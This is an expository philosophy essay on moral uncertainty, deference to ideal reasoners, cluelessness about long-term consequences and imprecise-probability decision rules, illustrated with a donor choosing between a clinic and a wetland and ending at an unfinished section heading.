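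He proposes a property-rights theory instead. It treats each verdict as if it owned an initial share of the resources equal to its probability, which it could spend or use in contracts with the others. Greenie would give 60 percent of her inheritance to the people verdict and 40 percent to the wildlife verdict, whatever the verdicts' scales or attitudes to risk. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant report in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in a similar way.

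Splitting the money would be a mistake if Greenie were uncertain only about the facts. If she were 60 percent confident that one of two clinics would save ten lives and the other none, she should give that clinic all the money. Lloyd accepts this but argues that uncertainty about values is different. His case is strongest when the verdicts have no common scale, because then Greenie has no total to maximise. But if the first table is right, a 60/40 split has an expected value of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4.8 = 5.52, compared with 6 for funding the clinic alone.

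### When the facts are uncertain too

Greenie may also be unsure whether the clinic will find a doctor. She can combine this factual uncertainty with her uncertainty about values in different orders, and Dietrich and Jabarian show that the order can change the result.

In their example, a person gives two verdicts equal probability. Both are cautious, and each values an even chance of 4 or 0 at only 1, although the average is 2. Option 1 has a certain outcome, worth 4 on one verdict and 0 on the other. Option 2 is a coin toss between an outcome that both verdicts value at 4 and one that both value at 0. So each option gives an even chance of 4 or 0, but in option 1 the uncertainty is about values and in option 2 it is about facts. Expected value can mean any of four things:

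| Method | Option 1 (values uncertain) | Option 2 (facts uncertain) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: ask how good each verdict finds the option, then average | 2 | 1 |
| Ex post: ask how good each verdict finds each final outcome, then average | 2 | 2 |
| Ex ante: ask how good each verdict finds the whole gamble over values, then average | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse: for each set of facts, ask how good the verdicts find the remaining gamble over values, then average | 1 | 2 |

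The standard method, which most of the literature takes for granted, applies caution to uncertainty about facts but risk neutrality to uncertainty about values. This is odd for someone certain that caution is right. The ex ante method applies the same caution to both. It can reverse Greenie's choice on the doubled scale, where the standard method favors the wetland by 9.6 to 6. Suppose both verdicts recommend strong caution, modeled by Buchak's formula with r(p) = p³. On the ex ante method, the clinic is then worth 0.6³ × 10 = 2.16 and the wetland 0.4³ × 24 = 1.54, so Greenie should build the clinic.

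Dietrich and Jabarian prove that all the orders agree if and only if the person is certain that the value of a gamble is the expected value of its outcomes, and few people can be that certain. Riedener's theorem avoids the problem because it covers only axiologies that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and measures their values by the resulting utilities. But anyone who agrees with Sen that those utilities may not measure value still has to choose an order.

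### If there is no verdict to discover

Riedener's question assumes that one axiology is true. On a reflective standard without independent truths about value, Greenie's 0.6 must be the probability of something other than an axiology being true. In *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor distinguishes two situations that people tend to confuse.

In one, Greenie has idealised values but doesn't know what they are. If she were perfectly wise and informed, she would reach the same verdict every time, say the people verdict. Her 0.6 is then the probability of a fact about herself. Only one column of the first table describes what she would value, so the case for averaging the columns is much the same as it was for Riedener.

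In the other situation, Greenie's values are under-defined, meaning that her beliefs and psychology don't single out one set of values as hers. Reflection may have no single endpoint, so she might reach the people verdict in 60 of 100 attempts and the wildlife verdict in the other 40, depending on what she read first. The numbers in the table are the same, but neither column is mistaken. She can still average them or hold a parliament, but she would be settling her own indecision, and Gloor calls this use of a parliament an ad hoc strategy. The 60 attempts also carry little authority, since someone had to decide which hundred attempts to count.

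Gloor sees nothing wrong with knowingly having under-defined values, or with forming a conviction where reflection leaves several options open. He compares this to athletic fitness. A marathon runner and a sprinter train towards different ideals, and the runner can commit to hers while admitting that the sprinter is fit too. But Gloor objects when people end up with under-defined values by accident because they assumed reflection would eventually give them an answer.

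Greenie usually won't know whether all careful reflection would converge on one verdict, but according to one argument she doesn't need to find out. If it would, she has much to gain by keeping an open mind and following that verdict. If it wouldn't, no verdict is better than another, so she loses nothing by having waited for one. She should therefore act as if reflection converges, however unlikely that is.

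Gloor discusses this bet as a wager on moral realism, because he thinks the relevant kind of realism predicts that philosophically sophisticated reasoners would converge. He thinks the bet makes sense for someone who sees several defensible moralities and feels drawn to none of them. But someone with a firm conviction can lose by it. Suppose Greenie has thought about wetlands for years and is committed to protecting them. She gives convergence a probability of 0.2. Deferring to reflection would gain her 10 if it converges, but if it doesn't, she would give up something worth 12 to her for a verdict no more correct than her own. The expected gain is 0.2 × 10 = 2 and the expected loss is 0.8 × 12 = 9.6, so she should keep her conviction.

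The argument for the bet counts that loss as zero. Gloor replies that Greenie cares about the wetland because of what it is like and what lives there, and that these reasons would be the same whether or not everyone else came to share them. This seems right, so the case for deferring depends on how likely convergence is.

It also depends on whether Greenie is right to be so confident in her conviction. A commenter on Gloor's essay asked how anyone could safely form moral convictions now, when better minds may later find arguments nobody has thought of yet. Gloor answered that having a conviction is little more than being very confident that one won't change one's mind, and that people can be wrong about that. He recommends open-minded reflection to anyone who doesn't fully understand the options, which probably includes most people who feel certain.

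### What it is worth to wait

If reflection would give Greenie an answer, she could keep the money in the bank until she has it. Suppose she could learn the verdict for certain. With probability 0.6 she would learn that it is the people verdict and build the clinic, worth 10. With probability 0.4 she would learn that it is the wildlife verdict and buy the wetland, worth 12. On the original scale, waiting is therefore worth

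0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 12 = 10.8

minus the cost of delay, compared with 6 for building the clinic now. She should wait if the delay costs less than 4.8. All of the gain comes from the chance that she will change her mind. If she would build the clinic whatever she learned, reflection couldn't improve her choice.

MacAskill applies this method to larger decisions. The head of a foundation can either save 1.5 million people from malaria or spare a billion chickens from factory farms. She is 99 percent sure that helping chickens has no value, but gives a 1 percent chance to the view that sparing one chicken is a tenth as good as saving a life. The expected value of helping the chickens is therefore equivalent to saving 1 million lives, so she would choose malaria. If she learned that the chickens mattered, she would switch and do the equivalent of 98.5 million lives more good. A 1 percent chance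 of learning this has an expected value of 985,000 lives, and MacAskill calculates that she should be willing to spend about 38 percent of her budget to find out how to use the rest.

These figures assume perfect information, which people rarely get from moral philosophy. If Greenie's reflection led her to the right verdict only 80 percent of the time, and she acted on that verdict, the expected value would be 0.8 × 10.8 = 8.64. Waiting would then be worthwhile only if it reduced the expected value by less than 2.64.

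How much value is lost by waiting can also depend on the verdict. Riedener points out that waiting to learn more is itself a decision under uncertainty about value. Suppose a year's delay would reduce the clinic's value from 10 to 9 and the wetland's from 12 to 9. Waiting for certainty would still be worth 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 9 = 9. But if a developer will drain the wetland before Greenie decides, the wildlife verdict would come too late to act on. Even if the delay didn't reduce the clinic's value, waiting would then be worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6, the same as building the clinic today.

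If Greenie's values are under-defined, reflection may not produce a verdict. Suppose she thinks there is a one-half probability that it won't, and that it would then leave her as undecided as she is now. The gain from waiting, before subtracting any losses from delay, falls from 4.8 to 2.4.

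## Deferring to an ideal reasoner's expectations

Suppose Greenie has settled her values and now believes that the animals in the wetland matter for their own sake. She still doesn't know what buying the wetland would lead to. A fully informed version of her would know, but Greenie doesn't have that information. An ideal reasoner with only her evidence, like the one that put the chance of petrol in the bottle at one in ten, differs from her only in how well it reasons. She can't consult this reasoner either, but she can form an opinion about what it would conclude.

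Jesse Clifton, in *Whose expected value?*, builds a principle on this idea and calls it Ideal Reflection. Let X and Y be unknown quantities, such as total welfare if Greenie buys the wetland and total welfare if she builds the clinic. Let E stand for her expectations and E* for those of an ideal reasoner with the same evidence. The principle is

E[X] > E[Y] if and only if E[E*[X]] > E[E*[Y]]

So Greenie should expect more welfare from the wetland than from the clinic exactly when she expects the ideal reasoner's expectation to be higher for the wetland.

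Deferring to the ideal reasoner's expectations can favor a different option from the one the reasoner would probably choose. Suppose Greenie thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the reasoner would expect the clinic to do better by 1 and a 40 percent chance that it would expect the wetland to do better by 10. The reasoner would probably choose the clinic. But on average its expectation for the wetland is higher by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4, so Greenie should expect more from the wetland.

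Clifton doesn't assume that people can always produce such numbers, so he states the principle in terms of comparisons. He admits it is a bit mysterious what makes a comparison without numbers an *expectation*, rather than a guess about the most likely result. He thinks the comparison should come from weighing, even if crudely, how plausible each outcome is against how much is at stake.

### The same evidence, better reasoning

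Ideal Reflection looks like a standard theorem of probability, the law of total expectation:

E[X] = E[E[X | future evidence]]

Suppose a survey of the wetland is due tomorrow. Greenie thinks that, after seeing it, she is equally likely to expect 100 nesting pairs of birds or 40. The law requires her to expect 70 today. If she expected 90, she would also expect tomorrow's evidence to lower her estimate, so she should lower it now.

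Now suppose she already has the survey, as 600 pages of raw data that she can't analyse. She thinks an ideal reasoner who worked through the pages would expect either 100 pairs or 40, and she considers the two equally likely. Ideal Reflection also leads her to expect 70 pairs, but here no new evidence is coming, and she is uncertain about what the evidence she already has supports.

The law of total expectation doesn't cover that kind of uncertainty. It follows from the axioms of probability, which treat a person as certain of everything that follows logically from what she knows. Someone who met that standard would already know the result of the analysis. Ideal Reflection is therefore an extra principle about how people who reason imperfectly should form expectations, and it needs its own defence.

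### Earlier reflection principles

The original reflection principle, proposed by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen in 1984, tells people to defer to their future selves. If Greenie knows that next week she will be 80 percent confident of rain on Sunday, she should be 80 percent confident now. The principle has exceptions. Someone who knows that by midnight she will be drunk and certain she can drive home safely shouldn't be certain of it this afternoon.

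David Christensen's Rational Reflection (2010) avoids that problem. Under this principle, a person's degree of confidence should match the one it would be most rational for her to have, whether or not she will ever have it. Clifton says that this principle and Wolfgang Spohn's Full Reflection, from *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (2023), are closely related to his own, though he found no exact match in a quick search of the literature.

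A more recent principle concerns possibilities that haven't occurred to the person choosing. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count someone as aware of a possibility if she could take it into account in her decision without first gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Their example, loosely based on events in Australia in the 1920s, is a conservationist who considers releasing a moth to eat prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She asks whether the moth will eat the cactus, but it doesn't occur to her that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself. The real moth did eradicate the cactus, but some other imported predators turned out badly.

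Steele and Stefánsson's Awareness Reflection principle, as Clifton describes it, is that people should defer to a version of themselves who has conceived of more possibilities. They defend it partly with a Dutch book argument, which is meant to show that someone who violates a principle can be led to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Clifton thinks that if people should defer to a version of themselves who is better in one respect, they might as well defer to the best version.

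### Whose expected value?

Effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can, often speak of *the* expected value of an intervention, as though it were a fact about the world. But in standard Bayesian theory, expected values depend on someone's degrees of belief, which can differ from person to person. Clifton wanted to make sense of this way of speaking.

His example is a page from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. The page describes explicit estimates of expected value as sometimes useful, but in many cases recommends rules of thumb and "good proxies for expected value". If expected value were just whatever a person's own beliefs implied, it would be hard to see what these proxies stood in for.

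According to Ideal Reflection, "the" expected value is the one that an ideal reasoner with our evidence would assign. This value depends on the reasoner's beliefs, but there may still be a fact about it that we can get wrong. A spreadsheet or a rule of thumb is useful if it gives us some indication of what that reasoner would expect.

This works only if there is a fact about what an ideal reasoner would expect. Clifton accepts that Carlsmith's doubts about finding a uniquely correct idealisation apply to ideal reasoners too, since they must have some starting probabilities and a method of revising them. If several ideal reasoners are equally good and expect different things, Greenie's own expectations may have to become less definite.

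### DiGiovanni's argument

In June 2026, Anthony DiGiovanni summarised an argument that he had developed in a series of essays on unawareness, the condition of not having conceived of some possibilities that bear on a choice. It concerns preferences based on an impartial comparison of all the consequences of two actions, for everyone and throughout the future. It has three premises:

1. **Normative premise.** To justify such a preference for A over B, we must in some sense "expect" that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would assign A the higher expected value. Otherwise the preference is unacceptably arbitrary.
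2. **Conceptual premise.** If our understanding of the possible consequences is coarse enough, we have no argument for "expecting" A's ideal expected value to be higher than B's, lower, or equal. We then shouldn't assign the actions exact expected values or force ourselves to make a best guess. They are incomparable.
3. **Empirical premise.** Our understanding of any two actions' consequences is that coarse, at least because of unawareness.

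It follows that an impartial comparison of consequences never justifies preferring one action to another, or preferring to do nothing. The conclusion applies only to preferences based on such a comparison, so someone can still have good reasons to keep her promises or be kind to the person in front of her.

DiGiovanni puts "expect" in quotation marks because he doesn't think we have literal probabilities for what the idealised self would conclude. He uses the word for any weighing, however rough, of that self's possible conclusions by their value and plausibility. He has also said that the argument doesn't strictly depend on deferring to an idealised self, although the normative premise is close to Ideal Reflection. The argument doesn't depend on expected value in particular, either. When a reader asked him in *AMA*, a question-and-answer session in July 2026, he agreed that the idealised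 self could aggregate the possible consequences in some other way.

### An interval that includes zero

An example with numbers shows how the premises lead to the conclusion. Suppose buying the wetland would do 10 units of good in the next few decades. It would also affect attitudes to nature for centuries, and those effects would come to either +1,000 or −1,000. They might be good if people came to care more about animals, and bad if people came to create more wild places full of hungry and diseased ones. If p is the probability that the long-term effects are good, the expected value of buying the wetland is

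10 + 1,000p − 1,000(1 − p) = 2,000p − 990

Doing nothing is worth 0. At p = 0.55, buying the wetland is worth 110, so Greenie should buy it. But she can't find a reason to choose 0.55 over 0.49, which would make buying it worth −10. DiGiovanni thinks she should represent her beliefs by a *set* of probability functions, which philosophers call a representor, instead of picking one number. If the functions in her set give p every value from 0.45 to 0.65, the expected value of buying runs from −90 to 310. Buying is better than doing nothing under some of these functions and worse under others, so the two options are incomparable, just as teaching and the gamble on the river were when Greenie's ideal self had a set of utility functions.

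The rule for choosing with such a set is called maximality. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities* traces the rule to Amartya Sen and defines it as preferring A to B if and only if A has the higher expected value on every probability function in the set. As before, an option is permissible unless another is preferred to it, so Greenie may buy the wetland or do nothing.

Two options can be comparable even when their intervals overlap. If Greenie could buy the same wetland with a better fence that did 2 more units of good and had no other effects, that option's interval would run from −88 to 312. The intervals overlap almost completely, but the better fence makes the purchase better by 2 on every function, so she should prefer it. DiGiovanni's empirical premise implies that real choices are never this simple, because a real fence would also have unpredictable long-term effects.

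In *AMA*, DiGiovanni suggested choosing the set by trying to settle on probabilities as an ordinary Bayesian would and, wherever the choice among several functions seems arbitrary, including all of them. He gave this answer instead of choosing either of the two options he was asked about: including every function that the evidence doesn't exclude, or only those with some positive support. He thinks nobody, Bayesian or otherwise, has a complete standard for how wide the set should be.

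### Malaria nets and wishes

Mogensen had already reached a related conclusion without relying on unawareness. Kruus and Mogensen (2024) present his example in *Summary*. The Against Malaria Foundation saves a child's life for roughly every $5,000 it receives, while the Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant the wish of a sick child. The Against Malaria Foundation seems the obvious choice for anyone who wants to do the most good.

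But saving a life has indirect effects on population, economic growth and politics, which continue for generations and could be good or bad. These effects may be much larger than the benefit of saving the life. Mogensen (2020), in *Maximal Cluelessness*, argues that if our evidence about them warrants only a set of probability functions, and if maximality is the right rule, we can't conclude that an impartial donor should prefer the malaria charity. The rule permits donating to either the malaria charity or Make-A-Wish, though Mogensen doesn't claim that they are equally good. He concludes that we lack a compelling decision theory that gives proper weight to the long term and the depth of our uncertainty and still supports the priorities that effective altruists usually recommend.

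*Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* objects that Mogensen understates the problem by leaving out important considerations that nobody has discovered yet. Such undiscovered considerations are central to DiGiovanni's argument, and they make it harder to reply that more research on population and growth would narrow the interval.

### Do unknown consequences cancel out?

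A popular reply is that if we have no idea whether the unknown consequences are good or bad overall, we should expect the good and bad ones to balance. In Greenie's example, p would be exactly 0.5, the long-term effects would contribute nothing, and the wetland would be worth 10.

DiGiovanni accepts this reasoning where the evidence is symmetrical. He agrees, for example, that the probability of either side is one half when a coin is drawn from an urn in which, for every coin biased towards one side, there is another equally biased towards the other. But he thinks we have reasons to doubt that unknown consequences are symmetrical. For example, some kinds of possibility occur to people more readily than others, which may bias the sample we know about. These reasons point in different directions, and nobody knows how to weigh them. With stakes of 1,000 on each side, even a slight asymmetry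 matters, since the wetland's value is already negative at p = 0.494.

He also argues from experience. People who care about animals may have thought it clearly good to persuade others to eat less beef, until they considered that many would eat chicken instead. A cow provides far more meat than a chicken, so the switch could harm many more animals. If new considerations have often reversed such judgments, they may reverse today's too.

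One participant in *AMA* wasn't convinced by this history. He remembered people discussing the beef problem when he first joined the effective altruism movement, and he thought the movement had since found better evidence about familiar possibilities more often than it had found new ones. DiGiovanni replied that people can have "coarse awareness" of a risk, meaning they know roughly that something could go wrong but don't have a detailed enough idea of how. He thinks this explains why people gave some known risks too little weight. But if coarse awareness covers every known risk that people misjudged, it becomes hard to distinguish from ordinary error, which doesn't show that we should stop making best guesses.

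### The chess player and the grandmaster

In August, the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) collected responses to DiGiovanni's argument. Several of the 76 essays submitted to an associated competition rejected the normative premise because it ties justification to an idealised self whose conclusions nobody knows.

One essay compares us to a weak chess player who can barely see two moves ahead. She has no idea what a grandmaster would play, but she can still have a good reason for a move, such as defending her king. According to the essay, her preference for that move isn't arbitrary, and neither is an altruist's preference when it's based on the best evidence the altruist has.

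In September, DiGiovanni answered objections of this kind by saying that the normative premise doesn't require anyone to *know* what their idealised self would conclude. If a person has exactly as much reason to think that her idealised self would assign an action the value x as the value −x, for every x, she should expect the value to be 0. The same reasoning applies to another entrant's objection that an ideal self might predict a coin toss while he could only say 50 percent. If he thinks his ideal self is equally likely to be certain of heads or of tails, his expectation of its confidence in heads is still 50 percent.

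The chess player also meets DiGiovanni's condition. Defending her king is a good reason for a move because such moves tend to help players win, and that is why she can expect a grandmaster to approve of it. But people learned which moves help by playing millions of games to the end. Nobody has observed all the consequences of a donation, so there is no comparable record of which donations turned out best. The analogy shows that the normative premise is less demanding than it first appears, but it does little to counter the empirical one.

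DiGiovanni also grants that we have *some* impartial reasons for many actions, such as saving a child from malaria. He denies only that our reasons favour such an action on balance once we include everything else it might lead to.

### Indirect evidence about a better judge

People often have evidence about what a better-informed judge would conclude, even when they can't follow the judge's reasoning. One entrant is confident that a very muscular man can lift more than he himself can, although he couldn't say how much either of them can lift. He also considers an action that might improve the world by P with probability p, or worsen it by Q with probability q. If he has reason to think that p is greater than q and P is greater than Q, he can prefer the action without estimating any of the four numbers.

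Maximality yields the same conclusion as his in that case, because pP is greater than qQ on every probability function that fits his beliefs. His disagreement with DiGiovanni is about whether anyone is entitled to those beliefs once P and Q include effects throughout the future.

Forecasting may provide more direct evidence. Some people predict difficult political events better than chance, so their intuitions about which actions do the most good might also be slightly better than chance. An ideal reasoner would then be more likely to agree with those intuitions than to disagree.

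DiGiovanni thinks this evidence has some weight, but he doubts that success over a few years carries over to the far future. *Should you go with your best guess?* argues that the record of precise forecasts in areas such as geopolitics doesn't settle how precise our probabilities should be, especially in unfamiliar areas. We would have to weigh this record against other evidence, such as biases in which possibilities occur to us. If we use intuition to do the weighing, we face the same question about how reliable that intuition is.

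Being right more often than not doesn't guarantee doing good in expectation. Suppose Greenie's intuitions pick the better action 51 percent of the time, gaining 100, and the worse one 49 percent of the time, losing 110. Following them has an expected value of 0.51 × 100 − 0.49 × 110 = −2.9. Better-than-chance intuitions are enough only if she also has some idea of how the gains compare with the losses.

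### Third options and coin flips

Thornley's (2026) competition-winning essay, *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, keeps the interval unchanged and adds more options. Thornley imagines a proposition X about which we know so little that our set of probability functions includes one that makes X less than 1 percent likely and another that makes it more than 99 percent likely. We can choose an action that saves 100 lives if X is true, one that saves 100 lives if X is false, or one that saves one life for certain. The table gives the expected number of lives saved under three functions in the set.

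| Option | X is 0.5% likely | X is 50% likely | X is 99.5% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 if true | 0.5 | 50 | 99.5 |
| 100 if false | 99.5 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 1 for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin flip between the two bets | 50 | 50 | 50 |

We can first consider the choice without the coin flip, between the two bets and saving one life for certain. Each bet is worse than the certain option on some function, so the normative premise doesn't allow us to prefer either bet to it. But on every function at least one of the bets is much better than the certain option, and Thornley finds it wrong to choose that option. He concludes that we can be justified in preferring at least one of the bets to it, which contradicts the premise.

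His second argument uses the coin flip and works even if the normative premise is true. If we choose the first bet on heads and the second on tails, the expected number of lives saved is 50 on every function in our belief state. That is more than the one life we could save for certain, so we can expect an idealised self to prefer the coin flip. This preference is impartial and justified, contrary to DiGiovanni's conclusion that there are no such preferences.

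More generally, with finitely many actions and a suitable set of probability functions, if an action isn't best on any of the functions, some random mixture of other actions is better than it on all of them. Thornley's example of such an action is a $5 donation to Make-A-Wish. For this donation to be best on some function, thinking harder about our present evidence would have to show that it is better than donating $4.99 and better than donating $5.01, and he can't see how it could.

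A commenter found a mistake in this test. The donation might be exactly as good as its neighbours, in which case it could still be joint best. Suppose we add to the table the option of saving 50 lives for certain. This option is never the only best one, but no mixture beats it on every function. Thornley conceded that comparing an action with its neighbours doesn't rule it out. We have to ask whether reflection could lead us to think the action at least joint best among all our options, which is a much harder question.

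Clifton also worries that someone who prefers the coin flip to the certain life knows that, however the coin lands, she will no longer prefer the bet she is left with. Thornley answers that preferring a mixture to each of its parts can be reasonable, as when someone flips a coin to decide fairly which of two people to help. But fairness isn't at stake in the bets on X, and Thornley himself describes a stranger result. Suppose the certain option saves 10 lives and a worse one saves 9. A mixture with a 60 percent chance of the worse option and a 20 percent chance of each bet has an expected value of 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 100 = 25.4 on every function, so we should prefer it to the certain option even though it will probably leave us with the option we know to be worse.

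Thornley advises choosing an action that is uniquely best on at least one function in the set, such as the one we would name if forced to. This rules out saving one life for certain, but it doesn't help Greenie choose. Buying the wetland is uniquely best at p = 0.65 and doing nothing is uniquely best at p = 0.45, so she may do either. Clifton, commenting as a judge, calls being best on one function "a very thin form of support" because the same action may look terrible on another (Aldred 2026, *Results*).

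The other two judges were Mogensen and DiGiovanni. They and Clifton gave Thornley the first prize of $2,500 but didn't award a further prize of up to $50,000, because no essay had significantly changed their minds. DiGiovanni was judging criticisms of his own argument, so their decision is weak evidence that the criticisms don't refute it.

### Degrees of support

Other critics blame maximality. *A note against the maximality rule* supposes that the probability of a pause in AI development reducing the risk of a catastrophe ranges from 0.45 to 0.65. Maximality then permits supporting a pause, opposing one, or ignoring the issue. The rule is also sensitive to outliers. If p in Greenie's example ranged from 0.5 to 0.65, the wetland would be better on every function, but adding a single function with p = 0.49 would remove her reason to prefer it.

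In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Vinding (2026) proposes that such preferences should come in degrees. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' intervals by the sum of their half-widths. The wetland's interval has a midpoint of 110 and a half-width of 200, and doing nothing has a value of exactly 0, so the degree of support for buying is 110/200 = 0.55.

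This gives Greenie some guidance, but the formula ignores uncertainty that two options share. The purchase with the better fence is better than the plain one on every function, yet its degree of support is only 2/400 = 0.005. One judge suggested taking the midpoint of the *differences* between options, which would fix this but could produce circular preferences. Another concern was that the midpoint depends on both ends of the set of functions, and nobody can say exactly where those ends are.

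### Bracketing

We can also keep some guidance by setting aside the consequences about which we are clueless and deciding based on the rest. Kollin and colleagues developed this idea in 2025 and called it bracketing. If Greenie brackets the wetland's effects on future attitudes, she is left with 10 units of good in the next few decades, so she should buy the wetland.

Deciding which consequences to bracket is harder when an action affects many people. Suppose buying the wetland would leave one villager worse off by 5. Its effects on two other people, Pia and Quentin, depend on an unknown probability. On some probability functions Pia gains 100 and Quentin loses 50, on others the reverse happens, and on the rest their results fall in between, but their combined gain is always 50.

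Under bottom-up bracketing, Greenie considers each person separately. She is clueless about Pia and about Quentin, so only the villager's loss counts and she shouldn't buy. Under top-down bracketing, she considers the largest group about which she isn't clueless, which is all three people. Together they gain 45, so she should buy.

The original paper rejected the bottom-up version, but another essay that shared second prize defends it. It argues that altruistic reasons come from individual people, so a group's total shouldn't override the only person with a definite complaint. In this example, though, buying the wetland is better overall on every probability function, and even the cautious rule of maximality recommends it. A method for coping with cluelessness shouldn't reject an option whose total is certain to be better in expectation.

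Bottom-up bracketing may not give much practical guidance either. As one of the judges pointed out, a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation seems to be good for some people in the far future and bad for others. If the verdicts for both groups are definite, bracketing doesn't remove them, and we are still clueless about how the benefits and harms balance.

*Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (DiGiovanni, 2025) applies the idea to moral views instead of consequences. If impartial altruism gives Greenie no verdict, she can set it aside and act on other moral views that do give one. Those views might favor keeping a promise to the villagers or helping the people she can see.

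But most of these views also care about consequences to some extent. In *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, one of the judges gives the example of saving two drowning children instead of one when nothing else distinguishes the choices. Almost any plausible view requires saving the two. This seems to be because saving two does more good, yet nobody can predict the long-term effects of the second child's life. Someone who brackets impartial altruism needs to explain why those effects don't make her clueless in this case too.

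## Which practical conclusions follow from which assumptions

What Greenie should do about the wetland can vary even when the facts about it stay the same. She should build the clinic on one scale for the wildlife verdict and buy the wetland on another, and if her beliefs are too imprecise, either choice is permissible. The answers differ because of rules such as completeness, independence and the Pareto principle, which theorists add to the claim that ideal attitudes determine what is good. Anyone who dislikes a conclusion can question the rules behind it.

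### Where the axioms get their authority

A theorist can build an axiom such as completeness into the definition of the ideal self, so that nobody with gaps in her preferences counts as ideal. But Greenie's well-informed self has no preference between biology and banking, even if banking pays €500 more, and there are many ways to complete her preferences. One completed Greenie would choose biology unless banking paid an extra €5,000, and another would choose banking unless it paid €5,000 less. Nothing in Greenie's psychology favours either of them. The definition therefore leaves Greenie with many ideal selves who disagree, and if we apply the Unanimity Rule to them, the two careers are incomparable again.

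The definition also needs a justification. Sobel defends idealising on the ground that the attitudes that matter are those toward things as they really are. This supports giving people information, but it doesn't obviously support making their preferences satisfy independence. Someone with Allais's preferences, which violate independence, may know all the odds and prizes. If a theorist says that no ideal self could share her preferences, she can reply that she sees no reason to defer to such a self.

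We could instead leave the axioms out of the definition and ask whether an informed Greenie would endorse them. The answer may depend on which informed Greenie we ask. One who weighs chances by Buchak's formula will probably endorse that formula, and one who maximises expected utility will probably endorse independence, but each endorsement comes from the attitudes it is supposed to support.

This approach must also answer Carlsmith's question of why coherence should override a person's other values. If an informed Greenie mildly wants to be coherent but is passionately attached to something that makes her incoherent, her own attitudes seem to favour keeping the attachment. Carlsmith thinks more can be said in defence of coherence, but he doesn't try to say it.

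One possible defence of coherence is that it serves a person's other values. Maurice, with his circular holiday preferences, pays €3 for three trades and ends up with the ticket he started with. He could have spent that €3 on something else he cares about. But this defence gives coherence only as much weight as the losses it prevents. Suppose Maurice could break the circle by ceasing to mind cowardice, but would pay €50 to remain someone who minds it. He would then rather lose €3 than break the circle that way.

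The defence is strongest where incoherence leaves a person with nothing to choose, as when each of Maurice's three holidays is worse than one of the others. It is weaker for completeness, because Greenie can avoid her pay cut by refusing any option worse than one she has given up. It is also weaker for independence if people can stick to their plans.

The remaining possibility is to impose the axioms on the actual person's choices, whatever her ideal self thinks of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents expected utility theory this way, as a theory of which options are permissible. One of its axioms, expansion consistency, says that if two options are both permissible when someone chooses from one set, they must be either both permissible or both impermissible in any larger set that contains the first.

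Greenie violates this axiom. Biology and the lower-paid banking job are both permissible until the bank also offers the same job for €500 more. Then only the lower-paid job becomes impermissible. To obey the axiom, she would have to either rule out a career her ideal self is content with or allow herself to take the same job for less money.

If a person's reasons come only from her ideal attitudes, it is unclear why an axiom that a theorist imposes should bind her unless her ideal self endorses it. If the theorist replies that rationality has its own authority, the practical conclusions rest partly on a theory of rationality, which an opponent can reject while accepting the reflective standard.

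Imposed rules for uncertainty about values may also lead to an endless regress. Greenie may not know whether to average over the possible verdicts, use a bargaining rule or follow the most probable verdict. If she must account for her uncertainty about values, it seems she should also account for her uncertainty about these rules, then about the rules for handling *that* uncertainty, and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Weatherson thinks this regress is fatal to the search for rational principles. Andrew Sepielli replies that it may still be better to account for more of one's uncertainty than for less. Philip Trammell has shown that, under moderately strong assumptions, the competing rules come to agree at higher levels of the regress, so Greenie could become certain which option is best while still unsure which rule is right.

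One can accept some of the axioms without accepting all of them. Anyone who wants guidance from an ideal self has a reason to reject cycles among the available options. She needs a separate argument for completeness and another for independence, and many practical conclusions depend on those two axioms.

### One choice under five sets of assumptions

Suppose Greenie has enough money for one of three projects:

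- S restores a stretch of river by a method that always works. It is worth 10.
- D uses the same method on a less important stretch. It is worth 5.
- G pays for an attempt to breed ash trees that resist a fungal disease. It has a 10 percent chance of success and is worth nothing if it fails.

Two ideal versions of Greenie agree about the river, which puts their values on a common scale, but ideal self 1 values success with the trees at 200 and ideal self 2 values it at 60. Each self set its values by judging how much the improvements matter, without considering gambles, so Greenie can change her attitude to risk without changing the values. G has a 0.1 chance of success, so its expected value is 0.1 × 200 = 20 for self 1 and 0.1 × 60 = 6 for self 2.

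| Assumptions | Value of G, compared with 10 for S | Greenie may choose |
|---|---|---|
| Each self goes by expected value, and Greenie follows the Unanimity Rule | 20 for self 1, 6 for self 2 | S or G |
| Greenie gives each self a probability of one half and maximises expected value | 13 | G |
| Each self squares the probability of success | 2 for self 1, 0.6 for self 2 | S |
| Greenie follows the likelier self, which is self 2 | 6 | S |
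| The chance of success is somewhere between 1 and 20 percent, and only self 1 counts | 2 to 40 | S or G |

If Greenie averages and gives self 1 a probability of q, G is worth 20q + 6(1 − q) = 6 + 14q and S is worth 10. Averaging therefore favours G whenever q is above 2/7, or about 29 percent, even if self 1 is the less likely of the two. If q is 40 percent, for instance, averaging favours G by 11.6 to 10, while following the likelier self favours S.

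Squaring the probability removes the disagreement between the two selves, even though they still value the trees very differently. A milder form of caution wouldn't remove it if a 10 percent chance still got a weight of more than 5 percent, because Self 1 would still prefer G.

In the last case, Greenie knows which ideal self counts but still gets no single answer. Self 1 would prefer G if the chance of success were above 5 percent and S if it were below, and the evidence allows either. Consulting self 2 wouldn't help, because G is worth between 0.6 and 12 to that self.

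Greenie shouldn't choose D under any of these assumptions, because S is available and always better. This is true even when both selves square the probability, which makes D better than G. To reject D, she only needs to rule out options that every ideal self ranks below an available alternative. That rule is modest, but it would stop her from paying the same price for half the benefit.

### Priority for the far future

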